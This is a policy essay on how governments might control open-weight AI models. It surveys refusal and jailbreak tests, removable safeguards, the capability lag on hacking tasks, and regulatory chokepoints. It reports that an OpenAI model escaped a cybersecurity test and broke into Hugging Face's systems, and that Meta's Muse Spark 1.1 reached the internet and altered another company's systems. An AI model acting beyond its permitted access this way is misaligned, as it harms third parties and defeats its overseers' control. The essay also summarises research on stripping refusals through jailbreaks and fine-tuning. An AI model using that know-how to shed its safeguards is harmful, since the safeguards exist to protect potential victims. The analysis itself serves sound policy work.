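Safeguards that users can't remove also stop some people who have a good reason to remove them. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model.

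### What CAISI found about refusals

CAISI has compared Chinese open-weight models with American ones several times. The starkest results are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. The testers combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into dropping its refusals. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

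Test results were less uniform by the following summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it that June. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. But when they asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks, without stating any harmful intent, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models did.

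CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. The institutes published this on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. At that point, Moonshot still had the only copies and could have changed the model before releasing it.

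These comparisons don't isolate the effect of openness. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the American models with their service's safeguards on and the Chinese models without any, because people who download them would use them that way. Part of the gap comes from the classifiers around the American models. The American group in 2025 included gpt-oss, whose weights are public. Open models don't have to be weak at refusing, and part of the difference probably comes from how much effort each developer put into refusal training.

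CAISI tested the models as their developers had trained them, which matters more for the second premise. It calls its results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because someone with the weights can remove its refusals first. Good refusal training still matters for the large majority of people who never alter a model. But GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss may not differ much for someone determined to misuse them.

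### Safeguards meant to survive release

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. Some researchers are instead trying to keep it out, or to stop anyone from putting it back.

The simplest way is to filter the training data. Before training, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, so that the model has no knowledge of it for a jailbreak to expose. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch on filtered text. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of biological threats, even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to add it. It took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

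In the same experiments, the filtered model could still use the answer when researchers put a scientific paper or textbook passage containing it into the prompt. This is a serious gap, because a model that can search the web may find what its developer left out, although nobody has properly tested whether a filtered model searches as well as an unfiltered one. Whether filtering works also seems to depend on how it is done, since OpenAI researchers found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity, and it may not suit cybersecurity at all, because defenders need to know much of what attackers know. That limitation is significant because CAISI's most worrying results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were about cyberattacks.

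Tamper resistance aims to make the finished model hard to retrain. In one version, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves little. Developers of these defences often report that they hold against thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues know of no defence that has lasted more than several hundred fine-tuning steps when other teams attacked it, and many fail within dozens. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Researchers often train the model against a narrow range of attacks, while somebody with the weights can choose any attack. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge these failures but think it is far too early to dismiss the approach.

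A third approach, modular training, lets a developer have both a model that knows a dangerous subject and one that doesn't. Anthropic and AE Studio, a company with an AI safety research team, worked on it in 2026. The developer trains the model so that what it learns about the subject collects in a separate group of weights. The developer can then delete that group before publication and keep the complete model for vetted users of its own service. This would allow a division similar to the one between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even when one of the two models is open.

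An earlier study by Shilov and colleagues, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), gives some idea of how durable the deletion might be. They used a related method to concentrate knowledge of biology in part of a small model and then removed that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard method of making a trained model forget. That is encouraging, but their model had about 250 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, and seven times a very small amount of fine-tuning may still be a small amount. Deleting a module also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

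None of the three lets the developer regain any control after release. Filtering has the best test results so far, but only for knowledge that a developer can separate from what ordinary users need.

### How closed models lose control

Defenders of open release reply that closed models leak too, and their standard example is LLaMA. About a week after Meta announced the model and began sending it to researchers who applied, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta had websites remove some copies, but others kept circulating. In January 2024, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model made by the French company Mistral.

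In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders. The leaks are good evidence that a company can't expect weights to stay within a large group it shares them with. They are weaker evidence that the weights of a model like Fable 5 would leak, because a thief would have to take them from the servers of Anthropic or a cloud partner. Such a theft is possible, and a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attempt it, but the developer can make it harder.

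A competitor can distill a model without stealing its weights. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot did it quickly, since Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 launched on 16 July. The copying seems to have been incomplete. On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. A developer whose model is distilled can lose its exclusive hold on some of the model's abilities, and it can't recall the resulting model. But it keeps control of the original and can close the accounts of customers it catches distilling.

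Customers can also misuse the fine-tuning services that some closed developers offer. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used these services to weaken a closed model's safeguards, and developers still can't reliably detect harmful training data that a customer has disguised. But the developer can inspect the altered model and delete it.

The safeguards on open and closed models differ mostly in degree. People can get around them in both, but this usually takes more effort with a closed model, and the developer can respond. The difference in recall is one of kind, because a developer can either reach every copy or it can't. This applies to leaked models too. Once LLaMA's weights were circulating, Meta had no more power over them than if it had published them itself.

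Publishing a model's weights makes the developer's loss of control certain. A developer that keeps them closed can still lose control if they are stolen or leaked, and the likelihood of that depends on its security. A government that relies on being able to withdraw a closed model is relying on that security too. If someone had stolen Fable 5's weights before 12 June, the Commerce Department's order would have cut off Anthropic's customers but left the thief with a working copy.

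## How many organisations make capable models, and how fast copies follow

The third premise of the argument about open models is that many parties, in many countries, hold or make capable models. These parties fall into groups of very different sizes. A handful of companies can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. About a dozen companies publish the weights of strong models. Many thousands of people and firms adapt those weights, and far more can run them.

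### Who trains, publishes, adapts and runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single index. In May 2026 four American companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had the models with the highest scores, and all four kept those models closed.

Computing power is a large part of the reason so few companies can do this. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about eleven times as many calculations as training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index. Matching a recent model evidently costs much less than being first, but it is still expensive. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, at 5.6 million dollars, excluding earlier experiments and staff.

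The group that publishes strong models is a little larger. It includes Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Amazon and Nvidia in the United States. Tunguz (2026), an investor, adds Thinking Machines, an American company that released a model with 975 billion weights in July 2026. OpenAI and Google publish only smaller models. Alibaba also keeps some models closed, and Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through an API. Companies decide whether to publish model by model, so the number of publishers could fall quickly. If only Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing, the best new open models would probably be noticeably weaker.

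Adapting existing models is much more common. Hugging Face passed two million public models in 2025, many of them altered copies of a far smaller number of originals. Most of these changes are modest, but they can be large. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the first long run. GLM-5.3 turned out to be much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. This shows that a well-funded group could start from somebody else's published weights and skip the most expensive stage. It doesn't show that a hobbyist could do the same, because Z.ai has skills and computing power that most people who adapt models lack.

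The number of people who can run a model depends on its size and on the hardware they can buy or rent. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. If that still holds, a new capability first reaches people who can rent a large machine, and some months later reaches people with a good home computer.

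### Estimates of the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The most detailed study of this lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July 2026. The study compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

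One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a way into a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI graded their difficulty, from 18 that suited someone with a technical background but little security experience to 8 that needed an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

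The other part used simulated computer networks. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it was new.

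AISI concludes that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 but not V4-Pro, whose lag on the network was longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, since it has fewer networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their lag may be slightly shorter than estimated.

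Other measures put the lag at three to ten months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 most resembled, and the lag in the table is based on their release dates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
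|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, on GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

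Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind at hacking than in general, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably more important. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer may fit its model to them, deliberately or because they end up in the training data. A private benchmark makes this much harder. If open developers fit their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do, estimates from those benchmarks of how far open models lag behind are several months too short.

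Definitions of the lag also differ. The LessWrong post sets a series of score thresholds and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. It dates each gap to the release of the open model that closes it. One of the gaps it assigns to Kimi K2.5 is ten months, even though that model was less than ten months behind the frontier.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests them. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a version of GPT that was only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had just scored 60. When closed models improve in jumps, an open model can be a few months behind and still much less capable.

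All of these estimates compare released models. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising Epoch AI's work, notes that closed developers may have stronger models they have not released, in which case the true lag is longer. Released models are still the right comparison for a government worried about what the public can get, but unreleased models also matter if it wants to know how much warning it could have.

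### Checking the estimate against The Last Ones

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. If open models lag by four to seven months, the first comparable one would appear between August and November.

An open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, managed it slightly sooner. In their July assessment, UK AISI and CAISI report that it completed the network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The two best closed models by then succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. So it could do what Mythos Preview had done, but not reliably. The network is also easier than most real ones, because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off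 alarms, and a route that its designers built in deliberately.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because it judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had justified its own restricted release of Mythos Preview by predicting this. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Tests by the security firm Irregular point to a level between these two assessments. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries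 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was Irregular's best result so far for an open model but still behind the leading models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of an open model matching a closed one. Moonshot offered it through its API in October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi did about as well as Mythos on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four and a half months behind when it launched and five when its weights came out. AISI judges that the lag between open and closed models has stayed broadly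 the same.

The prediction was about right. One open model succeeded once, a little early, and another matched a newer Mythos model by the end of the window.

That leaves regulators with very little time. The European Commission took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding on Meta's scam advertisements. If a legislature starts writing a rule when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, open models will almost certainly have that ability before the rule applies. A law already in force could work in time if it required tests and specified what happens after a bad result. Defenders can also move faster than legislatures. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during its restricted release.

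Restricting the newest closed models still delays wide access to their abilities, though perhaps only by about half a year each time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. By November, that was nearly true for the abilities closed models had in April 2026, but closed models had improved since then. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, describes how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest network AISI has built, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete.

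### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

Kimi K3 attracted more attention than any open model since DeepSeek's R1 and prompted a strong political reaction in Washington. When it appeared in July 2026, it was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's software, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, because it kept track of where it was in an attack and recovered when an approach failed. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored above zero on Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

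Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

Kimi K3 has about two and a half times as many weights as Amazon's Ergo. If its weights were stored as compactly as those in the smallest version of Ergo, they would fill about 1.6 terabytes of memory. At Ergo's ratio of chips to memory, the model would need about ten GB300 chips. A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many.

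People dispute how Moonshot caught up, including whether Michael Kratsios of the White House was right that it distilled Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain the model's uneven results, such as scoring below the leading American models' average of 76 per cent on ExploitBench. This is plausible because Fable 5's safeguards block dangerous requests about hacking, so somebody copying its answers would get plenty of good programming and few working attacks. But Kimi K3 would look the same if Moonshot had done less training on security or had less computing power.

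Distillation from Fable 5 can't account for all of Kimi K3. The public had access to Fable 5 so briefly that a developer could hardly have started and finished training a model of Kimi K3's size in that time. Distillation could have improved the last stages of training, which can make a large difference, as GLM-5.3 shows. Moonshot might also have used older closed models over a longer period.

Z.ai faced a similar accusation a month earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Models can also resemble one another for innocent reasons, because every developer trains on the web, which is now full of text written by earlier models. Distillation very likely helped some open developers,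 but the public evidence doesn't show how many months it saved them.

Knowing how much followers depend on distillation would help governments work out how to lengthen the lag. Closed developers can slow followers that depend heavily on it by detecting it and closing accounts, but this will achieve little if followers depend mainly on their own research.

### Open models in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places it in the class of models with about three trillion weights, and it can take in a million tokens at once. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its index in October. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. No open model had come so close to the top before. These scores aren't comparable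 with those from June, when the older Fable 5 scored 60.

AISI's tests put the same model about five months behind at hacking, which suggests that the lag has not disappeared. Both results may be accurate, because the index measures general ability, largely with public benchmarks. Moonshot may also have intended the model to be weaker at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before publishing the weights. If so, the removal had a limited effect, because the model still equalled Mythos 5. AISI has suggested that hacking skill now comes partly as a by-product of better reasoning and autonomy, and a developer can't remove those without spoiling the model.

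The best open model still comes from China, but governments in Europe and the United States now have sizeable open developers within their own jurisdictions. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own programming test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other programming tests.

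### What could widen or narrow the lag

Differences in chip supply could widen the gap between Chinese and American developers. Chinese developers have kept up with much less computing power, partly by using it efficiently. Keeping up may become harder if American companies keep multiplying the size of their training runs, or if export controls leave Chinese companies with fewer chips. A company short of chips also has less capacity to run experiments and to serve the customers whose payments fund the next model.

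Each year, better methods and hardware reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so more organisations can afford to match the previous year's best models. But the leaders benefit from the same improvements and can use the savings to build more capable models. Cheaper training therefore increases the number of followers without necessarily bringing them closer to the leaders.

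Open models are often cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI calculated from developers' advertised prices that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost 12.50 dollars a task and V4-Pro 28 cents. A low price can partly make up for lower ability if the model sometimes succeeds, since an attacker can make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. People who could not afford to train such a model can therefore still use it to do expensive damage.

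Closed developers could also hold back their strongest models. Followers could not then distil them and would learn less about which abilities are possible. Anthropic partially tried this with its restricted release of Mythos Preview, and open models came close within a few months. But other developers had not held back, and OpenAI made GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking, available through its API the same month. Holding back would probably delay followers more if all the leading companies did it, but it would also make the lag harder to measure, because outsiders would no longer know how capable the best models were.

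Open developers can also lengthen the lag, and some have begun to. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's similar one are short compared with a lag of several months. Withholding a single model entirely would lengthen the lag much more.

### Downloads and paid use

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, so figures such as the three million a month for gpt-oss-120b don't show that open models are dominant. An automated system may download the same files every time it starts a new server, which inflates the count, while a hosting company may download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. Small models also get far more downloads than large ones, because more people have the hardware to run them.

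Paid use, however, has favoured closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers buy access to many models, even though they cost around six times as much on average. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who find it easy to switch, so open models may have had an even smaller share elsewhere. Open models' share has probably risen since the study, which predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The study also leaves out people who run models on their own machines, whose use nobody can count.

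These figures support only part of the third premise. Many people in many countries have capable models and can alter them, but few organisations make the original models, and even fewer work at the frontier. A government concerned about an ability that only the newest models have still needs to deal with fewer than ten companies, most of them American or Chinese. After about half a year, that group may expand to include anyone who can rent ten chips.

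## Where rules can still reach an open model

Anyone who wants to use Kimi K3 needs a copy of the weights and computers to run them on. These usually come from a repository such as Hugging Face and a cloud company such as Together AI, and a government can give orders to both. This casts doubt on the fourth premise of the argument about open models, that governments cannot regulate anyone else in the developer's place. How far the premise fails depends on whom a government is trying to stop.

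Suppose a company abroad uploads the weights of a new model, about the size of Kimi K3, to a repository in its own country. Ten days later, American government testers find that the model can break into a typical company's network with little help. The developer's own government does nothing. Four parties want the model: an insurance firm that would process claims with it, an amateur who runs unsupervised software agents on the internet, a criminal group with money and skilled programmers, and a foreign intelligence service.

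### Chips and training

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious candidate because so few companies make them.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2026 the Commerce Department made clear that sellers also need a licence to send such chips to a company outside China if its parent company is Chinese, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain on the blog of the law firm Holland & Knight. Chinese developers could still rent chips that somebody else owned, for example in a data centre in Malaysia.

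A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. A seller needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Separately, the rule requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered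 in the United States.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores just under 16,000, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government's power over a foreign data centre therefore comes mainly from the centre's need for more American chips.

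DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same score as the H100. Together, those chips come to nearly three times the threshold. A company just below the threshold could have done the same training in about five months, so the rule would delay a project of that size without preventing it. The rule should have more effect on the much larger training runs that a frontier model now needs. It does very little to stop anyone from running a finished model, because ten GB300 chips are enough to run Kimi K3 and come to well under a tenth of the threshold.

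Some developers can also avoid American chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai had finished a very large site containing only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Others can buy chips on the grey market, which is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review, so a Chinese company may get permission to buy some of the chips it has trouble renting.

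Among lawful users, the burden falls on data-centre operators, who have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, and on Chinese-owned businesses with harmless work to do. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

A government can also regulate training. Chatham House proposes restrictions on developers whose training exceeds certain thresholds of computing power. Such thresholds would cover a large initial training run more easily than later improvements. GLM-5.3 gained its extra hacking ability from further training on an existing base, and a rule about initial training runs could miss gains of this kind.

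Rules about chips and training affect which models exist in the future, but in the imagined case they come too late because the developer has already trained the model. A shortage of chips might still limit how many copies the intelligence service could run at once, which matters if it wants to attack with thousands of agents.

### The developer before release

A government has the most control over an open model just before release, when the developer still has the only copies. It can require tests, ask for the results, impose a delay while defenders prepare, or forbid publication.

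Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the same requirements for open and closed models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of all models instead of a ban on Chinese ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), published ten days later, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, the model got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from tests the older one would face just because Meta decides to publish its weights.

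Before testing an open model, testers can remove its refusals, so that they measure what a malicious user would have. If the model can't plan a network attack even then, it matters much less that users can remove the refusals too. Someone might still add the missing ability by further training, but that takes more skill and money. This approach addresses the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless, since a user can remove its safeguards in minutes and then has a different model from the one that passed. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, but this is a weaker reply, because the developer of a closed model can see the attempt and respond.

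Such a rule applies to domestic developers, which in the United States include Amazon and Nvidia. It also has some force over foreign developers that want American customers. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of entering the American market. That would give Moonshot a reason to comply, because it has been asking American cloud companies for a share of their revenue. A developer that published its weights without seeking payment could ignore the condition.

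China's government can regulate Moonshot and Z.ai directly, so it is currently best placed to control the strongest open models, though it may not want to. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech that month but also called for "security and controllability", and concludes that China hasn't decided how to balance the two.

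American export law does little to restrict open models because it generally exempts public software. A January 2025 rule did control the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to a guide in the National Law Review, it exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one. Each larger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The government never enforced that rule, and a new rule in November 2026 removed the whole category.

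Congress or the Commerce Department could use export controls to require a licence to publish an open model. But export controls restrict what foreigners receive, and a developer can't publish a model openly on the internet for Americans only. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check each user's identity, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States.

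### Repositories

A government could require a repository to remove a particular model, block new uploads of it, confirm the identity of people who upload or download powerful models, or show where a model came from. An American order would apply to Hugging Face, an American company, but could affect ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China, only through pressure on Alibaba's American business.

A repository can easily remove a named file, but recognising altered copies is harder. Websites find known images of child abuse by comparing each upload with a list of digital fingerprints. A simple fingerprint of a model's file changes completely when somebody alters a single weight, so it would miss the fine-tuned and compressed versions that people upload within days of a popular model's release. The statistical methods that Casper and colleagues describe for tracing which model another was derived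 from might catch many of these versions. But a repository that used these methods strictly would also remove versions that researchers had made safer.

People can share weights without any repository, as they did with LLaMA. At 1.6 terabytes, a compact copy of Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to download over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is fast for a home, and about a day and a half at a tenth of that speed. That slows people down a little but won't stop anyone determined. But a person who downloads a file from a stranger can't easily tell whether somebody has tampered with it, and a business has good reason to care about that.

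The burden on lawful users depends on the rule. Identity checks would inconvenience students and deter people with political reasons to stay anonymous. Removing a model from Hugging Face would affect everyone who downloads it there, including a German hospital or a Brazilian university whose government had no objection to the model.

### Cloud companies

For the largest models, rules are more effective when applied to cloud companies than to repositories, because few people own ten data-centre chips and most have to rent them. A government could require cloud companies to refuse to run listed models, to identify customers who rent large machines, or to put filters on any powerful open model they host. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, opposes export controls but argues that firms providing access to models are often the best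 placed to act.

How well a rule works depends on what the company sells. Together AI, which sells answers from Kimi K3, loads the model itself and can see the requests. A cloud company that rents out bare machines may know only that a customer has rented ten chips for a month. To be sure which model was running, it would have to look inside the machine's memory. Banks and hospitals often pay for assurances that nobody will do that, and some recent chips encrypt the memory so that the cloud company can't. A rule for hosted models would therefore be cheap and fairly effective, while a rule for rented machines would have to rely on checking identities and investigating suspicious customers.

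A user turned away by American companies can try a host abroad, buy hardware or rent it under a false name. Lawful users have fewer options. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists analysis of sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses that depend on open models. People often choose an open model for such work so that no outside company sees the data, and compulsory monitoring by the host would remove that advantage.

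The government's powers over foreign customers are also unclear. Commerce's June order against Anthropic assumed that remote use of a model is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls that question unsettled, and Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, also doubts the assumption. If remote use isn't an export, Congress would probably have to pass a new law before Commerce could order a cloud company to refuse foreign users of an open model.

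### Firms that build products, and the people who use them

A model produces text, and it can delete a database or send money only if somebody connects it to a system that will carry out its instructions. Buytaert (2026), who founded the widely used open-source website software Drupal, emphasizes this point in *Responsibility follows control*. He compares AI to cars, where separate rules apply to manufacturers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol. A rule for firms that build products with a model could require them to limit what an agent can access, keep records of its actions and have a person approve those that can't be undone.

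These rules would apply to nearly every business that sells an AI product openly, and they would work equally well whichever model the product uses. Regulators of medicine and finance already supervise many of these businesses. Small firms would spend some time complying, and agents would be slower and less useful because part of their purpose is to act without waiting for human approval. The rules would not affect someone who builds a tool for his own use and leaves out the limits.

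The law can also punish people who misuse a model. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not an AI model helped, and an article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, opposes a ban on Chinese open models under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code". This approach places almost no burden on lawful users, but punishment comes only after the harm, and only if the police can identify and arrest the offender. A government could go further and ban possession of dangerous models, as it does with some weapons. Police could then act before an attack, but enforcing the ban thoroughly would mean searching private computers, and security researchers would need permits.

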